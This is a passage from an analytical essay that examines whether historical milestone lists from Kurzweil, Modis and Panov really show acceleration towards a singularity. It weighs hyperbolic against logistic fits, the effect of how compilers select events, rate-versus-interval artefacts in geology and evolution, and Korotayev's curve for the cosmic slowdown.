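2.5 × (1 + 1/2.67 + 1/2.67² + …) = 2.5 × 2.67/1.67 = 4.0 billion years,

which is the age of life in the same list. Every later phase, however many there are, fits into the remaining 1.5 billion years. At the revolution of 1950, Panov's limit was 54 years away, and ten more phases would have brought it to within about a day. Ord makes the general point that growth cannot reach a singularity unless the time for one turn of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero.

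This series is a hyperbola in another form. Each phase takes up the same fraction of the time left until t*, 1 − 1/α, or 63 per cent when α is 2.67. The rate of revolutions is therefore α/(α − 1) divided by the time left, or 1.6/(t* − t). Korotayev's constant for Panov's list is 1.9, but his slightly larger exponent lowers the curve in the distant past, so the two results agree well over most of the record.

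The conversion also works in reverse. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 for Modis's list means that each phase takes up about half the remaining time and is about half as long as the one before. Modis's phases shrink by a smaller factor than Panov's because his list has more milestones over a similar stretch of history. The constant depends partly on how finely a compiler divides the record, but the curve will be hyperbolic as long as the phases shrink by a steady factor.

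Panov called his formula a description and not a theory of evolution. He warned against using it for serious predictions about the far future, and he thought each of his dates could change by up to 30 per cent without harming the analysis.

### Modis's logistic curve

Modis fits his curves to what he calls complexity. Because he assumes that all milestones are equally important, this complexity is the milestone rate multiplied by a constant, so he and Korotayev are describing the same quantity.

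A logistic curve in calendar time begins as an exponential, so it cannot follow the milestones back through prehistory. Modis (2025) acknowledges this in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* and replaces calendar time with the number of the milestone (1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on). Fire and language are then as far apart on the axis as the internet and AI.

Because of this change of axis, Modis and Kurzweil mean different curves by "exponential". *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares an exponential with a logistic for Modis's original list of milestones. The exponential multiplies complexity by about 2.1 at every milestone, so each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the last. This is Panov's series with a different factor, and in calendar time it is a hyperbola. It puts the next five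 milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, converging on a limit in the early 2020s. Kurzweil's exponential has a fixed doubling time in years, so it has no such limit.

Modis found that his exponential and logistic fitted the 27 available values about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent one. He preferred the logistic, partly because of an analogy with entropy, which he defines as the information content of a system. If entropy follows an S-curve and complexity is how fast entropy grows, complexity must rise and then fall. His example is cream poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before the liquids mix and after they have mixed completely, but the swirls in between are complicated.

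The analogy is a reason to consider a peak, but not to expect one now. A cup of coffee is nearly a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as open. He also accepts that the link between complexity and entropy growth depends on his definitions and does not always hold.

His newer analysis covers only 14 milestones, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. In Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, he fits the slope of a logistic curve:

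complexity added = Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x−x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x−x₀)))],

where x is the milestone number. This is a bell-shaped curve. M is the total complexity that all milestones will eventually add, α (unrelated to Panov's α) sets the steepness, and x₀ is the position of the peak. The best fit has M = 0.1849, α = 0.8119 and x₀ = 13.71, with an R² of 0.980.

The fit uses only 13 points, because nobody can calculate a value for AI until the next milestone arrives. The bell curve's peak, at 13.71, therefore lies beyond the last point. All the points are on the rising side, and the last is the highest. Modis infers a coming decline because the climb has become less steep.

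### How strong is the evidence for a peak?

A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. An exponential with the same start is only 1 per cent higher when the logistic curve reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, 11 per cent higher at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and twice as high at the inflection point. Milestone dates can easily be wrong by that much, and a factor of two barely shows on the log-log plot.

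A bell-shaped curve separates from unlimited growth somewhat sooner. Modis's curve is four times lower than the corresponding exponential at its peak, and 2.4 times lower at the thirteenth milestone. But Modis notes that the two are practically identical until the Renaissance, his ninth milestone, so all the evidence for a bend comes from the five gaps since then. These gaps last 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If each had been 2.25 times shorter than the one before, as in the early part of his curve, they would have lasted 287, 127, 57, 25 and 11 years. Only the last two gaps are longer than steady acceleration would make them, and they depend on dating the nuclear age to 1949, the internet to 1995 and AI to 2023.

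A curve without a peak can account for the same gaps. Applied to the dates in Modis's table, the hyperbola 2.3/(2060 − t) fits the 13 values better overall than his bell-shaped curve, in both absolute and proportional error, and has one fewer adjustable constant. The gaps therefore cannot distinguish a peak around the present from an infinite rate a few decades away, and the hyperbola's better fit doesn't show that a singularity is due in 2060. The next milestone would help, since the hyperbola puts it in about 2039 and Modis in about 2050, but only if people could agree on what counts as a milestone.

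The physicist David LePoire noticed the same ambiguity in Modis's original data. In LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, he wrote that they could be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. He proposed an equation that combines the two:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²,

where y is the fraction of the eventual total. While y is small, the equation is close to dy/dt = ky², and y follows a hyperbola. As y approaches 1, growth stops. The growth rate in percentage terms peaks when y reaches one third, and absolute growth peaks at one half. A system obeying this equation would appear to be heading for a singularity through most of its history and would never reach one.

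Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* describes a similar "rounding-off" in population growth and attributes it to friction and the limited size of the system. Population has the advantage that it can be counted directly, whereas the milestone curve gives no independent measure of how close the total is to its ceiling.

### Can anyone extend the line?

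In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum, who accepted Kurzweil's forecasts of machine intelligence, criticized his milestone chart in *Washington Monthly*. The chart stopped about 30 years before the present. Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. If the trend was real, he argued, the Singularity should have been imminent rather than 40 years away.

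Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid. He said he meant the plot only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future. To make a forecast, he said, one should plot exponential growth on a linear time axis and check that the process will not reach a limit. He pointed instead to a chart of how long people took to adopt technologies such as the telephone and television. He also said that exponential and double exponential trends never reach a mathematical singularity, though they eventually reach "fantastic levels".

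Kurzweil is right about the axis, because on a straight line where each gap is about half the milestone's age, the gaps must shrink to zero at age zero, whatever year the author chooses as the present. Drum's date of "now" came from that choice. Korotayev avoided the problem by estimating the date from the data, which moved it to the late 2020s.

But Drum had filled in the last 30 years of the past, which the chart's axis covers, rather than extending the line into the future. Changing to an ordinary time axis would not make the curve exponential either, because the same milestones would still bend upwards on a semi-log plot. Nor would a straight line through adoption times show that the milestone rate is exponential. Kurzweil has a better defence in his appendix, where he argues that finite resources rule out an infinite result. If so, the milestone curve must break down before its singularity,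 and the past milestones cannot show how long before.

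## Could the choice of events produce the same curve?

Kurzweil was largely right that the straight line on his chart doesn't depend on which events he chose. Almost any list that runs from the origin of life to today gives much the same line if it includes a few events from each power of ten in years before the present, which weakens the chart as evidence.

### Six dates and a straight line

A list of six events could include the origin of life (4 billion years ago), the Cambrian explosion (540 million), the end of the dinosaurs (66 million), early humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and the Industrial Revolution (200). The choice of events doesn't affect the arithmetic as long as the dates are the same, because it uses only the dates.

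| Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of the event's age |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.46 billion | 87% |
| 540 million | 474 million | 88% |
| 66 million | 64 million | 97% |
| 2 million | 1.99 million | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 200 | – | – |

Each event is so much older than the next that the gap between them nearly equals the earlier event's age. On a log-log plot of gap against age, the five points lie on a line with a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.9999. The line through the 27 canonical milestones also has a slope of 0.99.

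To see why, let a milestone be *a* years old and the next one *b* years old. Then

gap = *a* − *b* = *a*(1 − *b*/*a*),

and taking logarithms gives

log gap = log *a* + log(1 − *b*/*a*).

The first term on the right gives a line with a slope of 1. The second moves each point below that line, but usually not far. If the next milestone is half as old, the point drops by 0.3 of a power of ten. It drops by a whole power of ten or more only if the next milestone is at least 90 per cent as old. No point can rise above the line, because the next milestone would then lie in the future. On a chart that covers eight or nine powers of ten, points confined to such a narrow band look like a straight line.

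Twenty events spaced 200 million years apart, from 4 billion to 200 million years ago, would form a level line instead of Kurzweil's curve, because the gaps between them are all the same. Twenty events scattered at random over the same period would have gaps of very different lengths, but the gaps would not get consistently shorter towards the present. Kurzweil's chart therefore rules out both kinds of spacing for the events on it, which crowd towards the present on every scale from billions of years to decades.

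Nobody can tell from the chart whether history or the compiler caused the crowding. If equally important changes had arrived once every million years since life began, there would have been about 4,000, probably none of them in the last 10,000 years. A compiler who wanted three events from each power of ten in age would have far too many candidates in the distant past and would have to accept smaller and smaller ones closer to the present. Selection alone could produce the line only if the standard for a "major" change fell roughly in step with an event's age; if the compiler held the standard constant, the acceleration is real.

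### Why the standard might slip

Recency bias is one reason to expect a falling standard. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post about Modis's data, argues that list makers want to cover a very long period and include events that matter to their readers. A logarithmic timeline lets them do both by giving the last hundred years as much room as the period from a billion to a hundred million years ago. If they space their events evenly along it, each milestone's age is a fixed multiple of the next one's, so the gaps between milestones are proportional to their ages.

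As an example of inconsistent standards, the post says that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many major events from the previous century as people now list for the twentieth. A modern compiler would probably group all those earlier events under "the Reformation" while listing radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately. The author cites no actual lists from 1600 to support this. The author also suspects that selection is only part of the answer, and that population growth could explain the acceleration over the last two thousand years.

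The limits of dating have a similar effect, even if the compiler is unbiased. Kurzweil wrote that a billion years ago not much happened even in a million years, but geologists would find it hard to tell if something had. Even a very good radiometric date has an error of about 0.1 per cent, which is a million years for a rock a billion years old, so two major changes 100,000 years apart would look simultaneous. The error grows with the age of the rock, so the shortest detectable gap grows too, in about the same proportion as the gaps on the chart.

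Critics have also objected to particular choices. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* asks why the personal computer is on the chart when spaceflight and the Moon landing are not. The choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil exaggerated recent acceleration, because adding spaceflight would have shortened the recent gaps and made the end of the curve steeper. The post also asks about the steam engine of antiquity, which led to nothing at the time. This is a more serious objection, because someone who knows how history turned out will tend to choose events that led to the present and leave out the dead ends.

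The biologist PZ Myers made that objection about the older half of the chart. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), another blog post, quotes him as pointing out that the biological milestones are divisions along the line leading to humans, and that the line leading to cows has similar ones. Cows and primates shared a history for the first few billion years, and Myers asked whether cows were on course to the Singularity then and whether they still are.

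We can test his point with a rough list of milestones in the history of cattle. Even-toed hoofed mammals appeared about 55 million years ago, the family of cattle and antelopes about 20 million, and the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, about 2 million. People domesticated the aurochs about 10,500 years ago and began systematic breeding about 250 years ago. The time from each milestone to the next is 64, 90, 99 and 98 per cent of the earlier milestone's age, so these events also fall along a straight line on Kurzweil's kind of plot.

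A defender of the curve could reply that people brought about the last two changes on the cattle list. Without those changes, the list stops 2 million years ago, while the human list continues through fire, farming and writing. Myers's criticism is therefore strongest against the biological milestones, where following a different animal would give different events but the same line. It is weaker against the human milestones, because nothing in the natural history of cattle since the aurochs compares with the invention of writing.

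### The same line from 1460

Kurzweil's chart counts time back from the present. If its straight line showed that the present is special, the line should bend when time is counted back from another date. The table tests this with five of Modis's milestones. It compares the gap after each milestone with the milestone's age, measured first from 2000 and then from 1460, just before the date Modis gives for the Renaissance.

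| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age, seen from 2000 | Gap as a share of age, seen from 1460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% | 47% |
| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% | 44% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% | 58% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% | 57% |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% | 53% |

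*Calculated from the canonical milestones.*

The two columns were bound to agree for the oldest milestones, because 540 years is tiny compared with 35,000. The last two rows are a fairer test, and the gap there also stays close to half the milestone's age. A scholar in 1460 with these five dates would have drawn almost the same straight line, and it would have appeared to lead to 1460.

The test stops working at the next entry. Modis puts the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests together at AD 560 and lists nothing more until 1461. Seen from 1460, that gap equals the milestone's entire age, because the list has no events in the nine centuries before the scholar's own time. But someone living around 2000 chose the events, and a scholar of 1460 would have known of many others from those centuries and would probably have thought some of them momentous.

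The same idea can be tried on the whole list. Imagine a compiler in 1900 whose milestones had exactly the same ages as Modis's, counted back from 1900. The recent places would be easy to fill:

- X-rays in 1895
- railways and the telegraph around 1850
- Alessandro Volta's battery in 1800
- calculus around 1675
- the Black Death in the mid-fourteenth century
- the fall of Rome in the fifth century

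A century makes no difference to the older milestones. Moving every date back by a hundred years also moves the fitted singularity back by a hundred years, so Korotayev's method would have given 1929, with the same exponent and R². Anyone who thinks the twentieth century brought larger changes than the nineteenth will consider the 1900 list inferior. They may be right, but that is a judgement about the events, and the straight line is not evidence for it.

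Korotayev notes that in 1909 Henry Adams tried to calculate such a date from human history. One version of the calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, as one would expect if these dates simply follow the author's own time. The other gave 2025, close to the dates that Korotayev himself found more than a century later, which counts against that explanation.

### Is the singularity always near?

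Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalized this dependence on the observer in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He reprinted Drum's extended version of the "Countdown" chart and argued that a chart drawn at almost any point on the line would have shown the singularity happening then. Benjamin Franklin would have seen this if he had drawn the chart in 1800, as would anyone who drew it when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared. Kelly called the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves with the observer.

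Modis's dates roughly support the example, although Franklin died in 1790. As a share of each milestone's age in 1800, the time until the next milestone is 56 per cent for agriculture, 52 for writing, 45 for the Greeks, 73 for the fall of Rome and 93 for the Renaissance. The last two are high, but not high enough to bend a log-log line noticeably.

Kelly also applied the argument to graphs with ordinary time axes, where an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards at its right-hand end. He credits Philip Winston with a series of pictures in which the curve continues for another ten years, then another ten. Each time, redrawing the vertical scale to fit the new values flattens the part that used to look vertical, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

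Kelly claimed too much, however. He wrote that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at time zero, but events at even intervals produce a level line. His argument about ordinary time axes holds for exponential growth, where dates differ only in scale. A hyperbola does have a special date, its singularity. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, the singularity was 569 years away in 1460, and the rate of change would take about 285 years to double. By 1800 the singularity was 229 years away and the doubling time was about 115 years. If the milestones followed that curve, the singularity was once far away and has come closer. Kelly's argument is a good objection to reading a date off Kurzweil's chart, where the author chooses the zero point, but not to estimating a date from the data.

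Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeated his objection to extending the log-log line. He agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences make a particular stretch special. His singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but an outside observer has trouble seeing past it. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings changed the world by taking the internet from 10 million nodes to 80 million.

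Kurzweil's reply is a good answer to Kelly, but it makes the milestone chart irrelevant to the forecast date, which then depends on trends in computing and on what computers can do at each level of power. The chart remains only as evidence that change accelerated in the past. The choice of events could make change appear to accelerate, and the reply does not address that possibility.

Kelly has since narrowed his claim. A reader of the essay, which Kelly reposted on Substack, argued in 2026 that a smooth curve can't rule out a phase transition, in which the rules change abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed and said such a transition could come "any day now". It would not have to follow an accelerating series of milestones.

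### Rates that fall as the interval grows

Geologists and biologists have found a related problem in quantities they can measure. In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler described how sediment seems to build up more slowly when the rate is averaged over a longer interval. Suppose a flood leaves 10 centimetres of mud in a day, but only one metre builds up over a thousand years because of erosion and long quiet spells. The rate is 36.5 metres a year over the day and one millimetre a year over the millennium. Geologists can measure rates for recent deposits over short intervals, but for ancient deposits they can mostly use only long intervals. A graph of these rates against age would appear to show deposition speeding up towards the present even if floods had always been the same.

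The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich drew attention to the same pattern in evolution in 1983. Biologists calculate an evolutionary rate by dividing an amount of change, such as the growth in a species' body size, by the time it took. In logarithms,

log rate = log change − log time.

If the amount of change is unrelated to the length of the interval, a plot of log rate against log time has a slope of −1. Shorter intervals will then have higher rates, regardless of how the organisms evolved.

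De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, set out the general rule that the slope of rate against time equals the slope of change against time, minus one. If change builds up in proportion to time, the slope is 0 and the rate is constant. If a trait drifts at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, which gives a slope of −1/2. If natural selection holds a trait near a fixed optimum, change stops accumulating and the slope approaches −1. Rates can rise with interval length only when change accelerates. De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six datasets, including body sizes, fossil groups and family trees of living species, and found that differences in interval length explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the relationship between rate and time.

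Measurement error can produce the same pattern. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) splits the estimated rate into the true rate and an error divided by time. A species' teeth might never change in size, yet two sets of measurements could differ by 0.1 millimetres through error. If the samples are ten years apart, the teeth seem to have changed by 0.01 millimetres a year. If they are a million years apart, the apparent rate is 100,000 times lower. The error is no larger for recent samples, but dividing it by time produces a hyperbola.

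To see how much this matters, O’Meara and Beaulieu fitted the equation

rate = *h*/*t* + *mt* + *b*,

where *t* is the time interval, *h* the size of the hyperbolic part, *m* a steady trend and *b* a constant rate. They used five datasets, on DNA changes, body size (two sets), the formation of new species and recent extinctions. The best fit for every one of them had a positive hyperbolic part, which accounted for much of the relationship between rate and time. They then shuffled the amounts of change among the intervals at random, and the graphs still looked essentially the same.

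The shuffling follows a story the statistician Karl Pearson told in 1897. An imp mixes up the bones of different skeletons. A biologist who doesn't know this divides the lengths of the thigh and shin bones in each supposed skeleton by the length of the upper-arm bone. The biologist takes the close correlation between the two ratios as a sign that the bones belong together, but the ratios are correlated because they share a denominator.

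In simulations with a lot of noise, O'Meara and Beaulieu's method sometimes found trends where the true rate was constant. But the randomised data don't depend on that method, and they show that a hyperbola can appear even when the order of events carries no information.

The milestone rate is an extreme case of this kind of ratio, because its numerator is always one milestone. Plotted against the length of the gap, it must have a slope of exactly −1. Kurzweil and Korotayev instead put a milestone's age, or the time left before a fitted date, on the horizontal axis. There, the artefact comes from the choice of dates. Division alone cannot create acceleration on that axis, as the level line for evenly spaced events shows. But when a list spreads its events over many powers of ten, each gap is a large share of the milestone's age, so age becomes almost a substitute for the length of the gap.

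Biologists can partly separate real acceleration from the effect of interval length by comparing short intervals from different periods to see whether change was faster in the recent ones. The milestone lists can't be tested this way, because nearly all their short intervals are recent and all their long ones are ancient.

### Do two independent lists settle the matter?

Korotayev was at first sceptical of the milestone lists. He had many complaints about the accuracy of the descriptions, the selection of events and the dates, and was not surprised that most historians shared them. He began to take the lists seriously only when his curves for Modis's and Panov's lists were almost identical, although neither compiler had used his formula.

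The two men worked separately, but not every point of agreement is separate evidence, because some would appear in almost any two lists of this kind.

| | Modis | Panov | Main source of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.003 | 1.01 | Dates spread over many powers of ten |
| Singularity date | 2029 | 2027 | Both lists have milestones in 1950 and the 1990s |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 | Mostly the range of dates, partly their regular spacing |
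| Constant | 2.05 | 1.89 | Similar number of milestones in each power of ten |

The geometry of the plot nearly fixes the exponent, which is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes. If the gap between each milestone and the next is between a tenth of the milestone's age and its full age, a line joining the oldest and most recent points over eight powers of ten will have a slope within one eighth of 1. Real lists give slopes closer to 1 because their errors partly cancel. For 27 dates scattered at random on a logarithmic scale from ten billion years ago to five years ago, the slope would typically be within about 0.04 of 1.

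The same random dates would give an R² of about 0.97, so a very high value is also unremarkable on a plot that covers such a wide range.

Modis's and Panov's milestones are still more regularly spaced than the random list. Measured from 2000, Modis's gaps are all between 34 and 90 per cent of the milestones' ages, and Panov's are between 38 and 82 per cent. Random dates would often fall much closer together. A real hyperbolic process would explain such regular spacing, but so would the way people divide history into periods. Modis merged neighbouring dates, and a compiler such as Panov is unlikely to name one revolution immediately after another.

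The agreement on the date comes mostly from the last few entries. The next milestone after 1950 comes 45 years later in Modis's list and 41 years later in Panov's. A hyperbola with a constant of about two puts the singularity about two gaps after the milestone that starts the gap, so these gaps imply 2040 and 2032. The earlier gaps pull the estimates back to the late 2020s. If Modis had included the 1969 Moon landing, the gap before it would have implied 1988 and the gap after it 2021.

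The date depends more on the method than on the list of events. Panov's formula and Korotayev's give dates 23 years apart for Panov's events, while Korotayev's results for the two lists differ by only two years.

Korotayev's other argument concerns world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population from AD 1 to 1958 followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in late 2026. Korotayev puts its exponent at 0.99. Demographers estimate population without a list of milestones, so geometry does not force this result, and it is better evidence of acceleration than either list. But the population data cover less than a millionth of the time since life began, and Korotayev admits that the match between the hyperbola's date and Panov's owes a good deal to coincidence.

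He also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin as a sign of a deeper link. Fomin found that population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's human revolutions and the next, while the intervals shrank by about the same factor. This match adds little evidence, because it follows from the shapes of the two curves. If population is inversely proportional to the number of years left before 2027, it grows by a factor of 2.7 whenever that number shrinks by a factor of 2.7. Any list of dates spaced so that the time left shrinks by that factor at each step will produce the same match, even if the dates were chosen without regard to what happened on them.

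### What would be better evidence?

A fairer list would need a definition of a major change before anyone looked at the dates. It is difficult to write one that applies equally to bacteria, mammals and machines, but narrower lists are possible. For example, biologists could count new body plans, and historians could count new sources of power. Several people should classify the same events separately to show how often they disagree, and none of them should know what curve the organisers hope to find.

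Old chronologies offer a direct test of recency bias. If authors in 1700, 1800 and 1900 each crowded their milestones into their own recent past, and later authors dropped most of those events, the earlier authors must have applied a lower standard to recent events. If authors writing long afterwards still list more milestones for 1800 to 1900 than for 1700 to 1800, that would support real acceleration. The comparison could cover only the last few centuries, but those centuries determine the singularity date.

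Another test would use short intervals from the distant past. Where rocks preserve an unusually detailed sequence, researchers could count the changes in equal spans of time from several periods and see whether the later periods contain more. This would separate the effect of age from the effect of interval length, which the milestone charts cannot do.

Measuring a quantity at equal intervals avoids having to choose events. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting accumulated change against time instead of dividing change by time. A steady process then gives a straight line, an accelerating one curves upwards, and short intervals don't appear faster just because they are short. For human history, the quantity could be population, energy use or output per person. Each measures only one aspect of change, and the early estimates are poor, but their errors don't automatically produce a hyperbola.

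Even measured quantities need correction for gaps in the record. *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* (Reijenga and Close, 2025) examines how fast groups of organisms gained species. Earlier researchers had found higher rates in groups that lasted less time, and some took this as a sign that evolution works differently over short and long periods. When Reijenga and Close controlled for sampling bias, the pattern disappeared from the fossil record. Nobody can yet make the same correction for milestones, because nobody knows how many major changes the compilers missed.

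## Did the pace of change rise or fall before life?

Before life began, major changes in the universe came further and further apart. Several happened in the first second after the Big Bang, while the last one before the Sun took billions of years. A single accelerating curve therefore cannot describe the whole period from the Big Bang to the present.

### From the first second to the Sun

In the standard account, the universe began extremely hot and dense and has been expanding and cooling ever since. New structures appeared once it was cool enough for them to survive. Quarks moved freely for the first hundred-thousandth of a second, then joined to form protons and neutrons. Within about 15 minutes, some of these fused into the nuclei of helium and other light elements, a process called nucleosynthesis.

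The universe took about another 370,000 years to cool enough for nuclei to hold on to electrons. This step, called recombination, produced the first neutral atoms and let light travel freely. Gravity then took more than a hundred million years to gather gas into the first stars. Those stars made heavier elements and, when they exploded, scattered them into the gas that formed later stars, including the Sun.

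Korotayev took dates for this sequence from cosmology textbooks and other sources. The table leaves out his two earliest phases.

| Change | Time after the Big Bang | Wait until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, a proposed burst of very fast expansion, ends | 10^−32 seconds | A trillionth of a second |
| The weak and electromagnetic forces separate | 10^−12 seconds | A hundred-thousandth of a second |
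| Quarks form protons and neutrons | 10^−5 seconds | 1 second |
| Neutrinos start to travel freely | 1 second | 9 seconds |
| Nucleosynthesis begins | 10 seconds | 16.5 minutes |
| Nucleosynthesis ends | 17 minutes | 18,000 years |
| Recombination begins | 18,000 years | 352,000 years |
| Recombination ends | 370,000 years | 150 million years |
| First stars | 150 million years | 850 million years |
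| Second generation of stars | 1 billion years | 8.2 billion years |
| Stars like the Sun predominate | 9.2 billion years | – |

Every wait is longer than the one before. The first row is the least certain, since inflation remains a hypothesis. Physicists have better evidence for the rest, because particle accelerators can reach the energies of the first trillionth of a second and the amount of helium in the universe matches the predictions for the first few minutes. The last date, 4.6 billion years ago, is also doubtful. It marks the formation of the solar system, but stars rich in heavy elements had already been forming in the Milky Way for billions of years. Moving the date back by four billion years would still leave the last wait as the longest.

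Citing the physicist Steven Weinberg's book *The First Three Minutes*, LePoire, Korotayev and Grinin (2024) write in *Introduction to this Special Issue* that much of the potential for complexity, in the form of forces, particles and their interactions, already existed within minutes of the Big Bang.

### Kurzweil's Law of Time and Chaos

Kurzweil himself described this slowdown in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His "Law of Time and Chaos" holds that the time between "salient events" in a process "expands or contracts along with the amount of chaos". He defined salient events as those that change the nature of the process or greatly affect its future.

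Kurzweil's law has two parts. Under the Law of Increasing Chaos, growing disorder lengthens the time between salient events, and his example was the early universe. Under the Law of Accelerating Returns, growing order shortens that time, as in the evolution of life and technology. This second part is the law behind his later charts.

Kurzweil's 2005 book is mostly consistent with this. In the caption to the "Countdown to Singularity" chart, he claims continual acceleration only for biological evolution and human technology. The chart of canonical milestones fits less well, because it starts with the formation of the Milky Way, which by Kurzweil's own law belongs to the process that was slowing down. *The Singularity in Big History*, by Korotayev and LePoire, likewise describes the series behind the 2029 singularity date as running from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA.

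Kurzweil avoided an early slowdown by dropping the Big Bang. The first three dates in Modis's original list are 15.5, 10 and 4 billion years ago, so the wait between changes rose from 5.5 billion years to 6 billion. The Milky Way still falls close to the line on the log-log chart, because the wait after it is 60 per cent of its age. Most of the changes before it would fall far below the line. Nucleosynthesis ended about 13.8 billion years ago, so the line implies a wait of roughly seven billion years for the next change, but the wait in Korotayev's list was 18,000 years.

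The law describes the slowdown correctly, but chaos is a poor explanation for it. The critic Edward Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, found Kurzweil's argument about order and chaos more startling than his forecasts about machines, and thought it would change how people understand technology if someone could formalize it. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, is the obvious way to formalize chaos in the early universe, but it doesn't explain the slowdown. In the standard account, the entropy of matter and radiation in a region expanding with the universe stayed almost constant from the first seconds to recombination, while the wait between changes grew from seconds to hundreds of thousands of years. Temperature doesn't work as a measure of chaos either, because it fell as the waits got longer.

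### Korotayev's mirror image

Korotayev turned the cosmic sequence into a rate in much the same way as he had the milestones on Earth. For each of 13 phases, he divided one by the length of the phase in years, and he plotted the result against the midpoint of the phase. The best fit was

rate = 0.549/*t*^0.998,

where *t* is the number of years since the Big Bang. The exponent is so close to 1 that he simplified the formula to 0.549/*t*. Whenever the universe becomes ten times older, the rate falls to a tenth. His curve for the Earth does the reverse as the singularity approaches, and he calls the relationship between the two "a perfect symmetry".

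The R² of the cosmic fit is 0.999996, and Korotayev concedes that this "seems too good". Because the events are spread so widely, like those on Kurzweil's chart, defining the rate as one divided by the gap between events produces the curve whatever the data. He concludes that the fit is not a good test of a singularity trend.

The constant comes from the method too. If a phase begins at time *a* and ends at time *b*, then

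rate × midpoint = (*a* + *b*) / (2(*b* − *a*)).

This is about one half when *b* is much larger than *a*, and 0.61 when *b* is ten times *a*. In all 13 phases, *b* is at least six times *a*, so every point had to lie between 0.5/*t* and 0.7/*t*, and a constant of 0.549 was almost inevitable.

Korotayev left out two well-known transitions because neither clearly increased complexity. Matter came to outweigh radiation about 47,000 years after the Big Bang, and dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, came to dominate after 9.8 billion years. He reports that including them makes no significant difference. Dark energy took over only 600 million years after the last date in his list, which would put a point nearly 30 times above his curve, but that hardly affects a fit that covers about 60 powers of ten.

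His alternative test uses the order of events. If each event's time is a fixed multiple of the previous event's, a plot of the logarithm of time against the event's number gives a straight line. With ten events, the R² was 0.97, and each event's time was on average about 40 million (10^7.6) times the previous event's.

This is a fairer test, but its result depends heavily on which events are chosen. For all 13 dates that end or separate the phases in his list, it gives an R² of 0.89 and an average step of 5.1 powers of ten, though individual steps range from less than one power of ten to twenty. The slowdown is obvious in either version, but the evidence for a constant multiple is weak.

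Rival schemes use very different factors. LePoire and colleagues mention one by Nick Hoggard with a factor of about 4.67, a constant from chaos theory, and one by Sergey Grinchenko with a factor of about 15. They take this variety as a sign that the field needs better criteria for its sequences.

#### Why the universe slowed down

The cooling of the universe is a better reason to believe in the slowdown than the fit is. While radiation dominated, the temperature fell in proportion to one divided by the square root of time, so the universe had to become a hundred times older for its temperature to drop tenfold. Changes that depended on reaching particular temperatures therefore had to come further and further apart.

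Korotayev notes that some of the important energies in physics are roughly a thousandfold apart. The mass of a proton corresponds to about 1 billion electronvolts, a typical change in a nucleus to 1 million, the removal of electrons from atoms to about 1,000, and a chemical bond to 1. The figure for removing electrons is loose, since removing hydrogen's takes only 13.6. If the steps were exactly a thousandfold, the universe would be a million times older at each step than at the one before. That is six powers of ten, fairly close to his fitted 7.6. Nobody knows why the energies are spaced this way.

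He argues that the link with cooling shows the cosmic curve isn't just "some dubious numerological exercise". His argument holds for the slowdown but not for the exact formula, which follows from the definition of the rate. He also finds that the rate is proportional to the square of the radiation's energy, but this adds nothing new, because the rate must be close to a constant divided by time and the energy is inversely proportional to the square root of time. Cooling also can't explain the whole sequence, because after recombination the timetable depended mostly on gravity and the lifetimes of stars.

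Different causes also limit how much the symmetry can mean. The universe cooled regardless of which structures had formed in it, whereas Korotayev attributes the later acceleration on Earth to complex systems producing further complexity faster. He leaves open why such different mechanisms would produce matching curves. The curves match partly because he calculated both rates from gaps between events spread over many powers of ten in time.

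The two curves also don't meet four billion years ago, when life was beginning. At that point, the cosmic curve gives one transition every 18 billion years, and his curve for Modis's list gives one every two billion. Both constants depend on how finely the record was divided, and the subject changes from the whole universe to one planet, so the ninefold jump isn't evidence that life suddenly sped up change.

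### Energy flow as a measure of complexity

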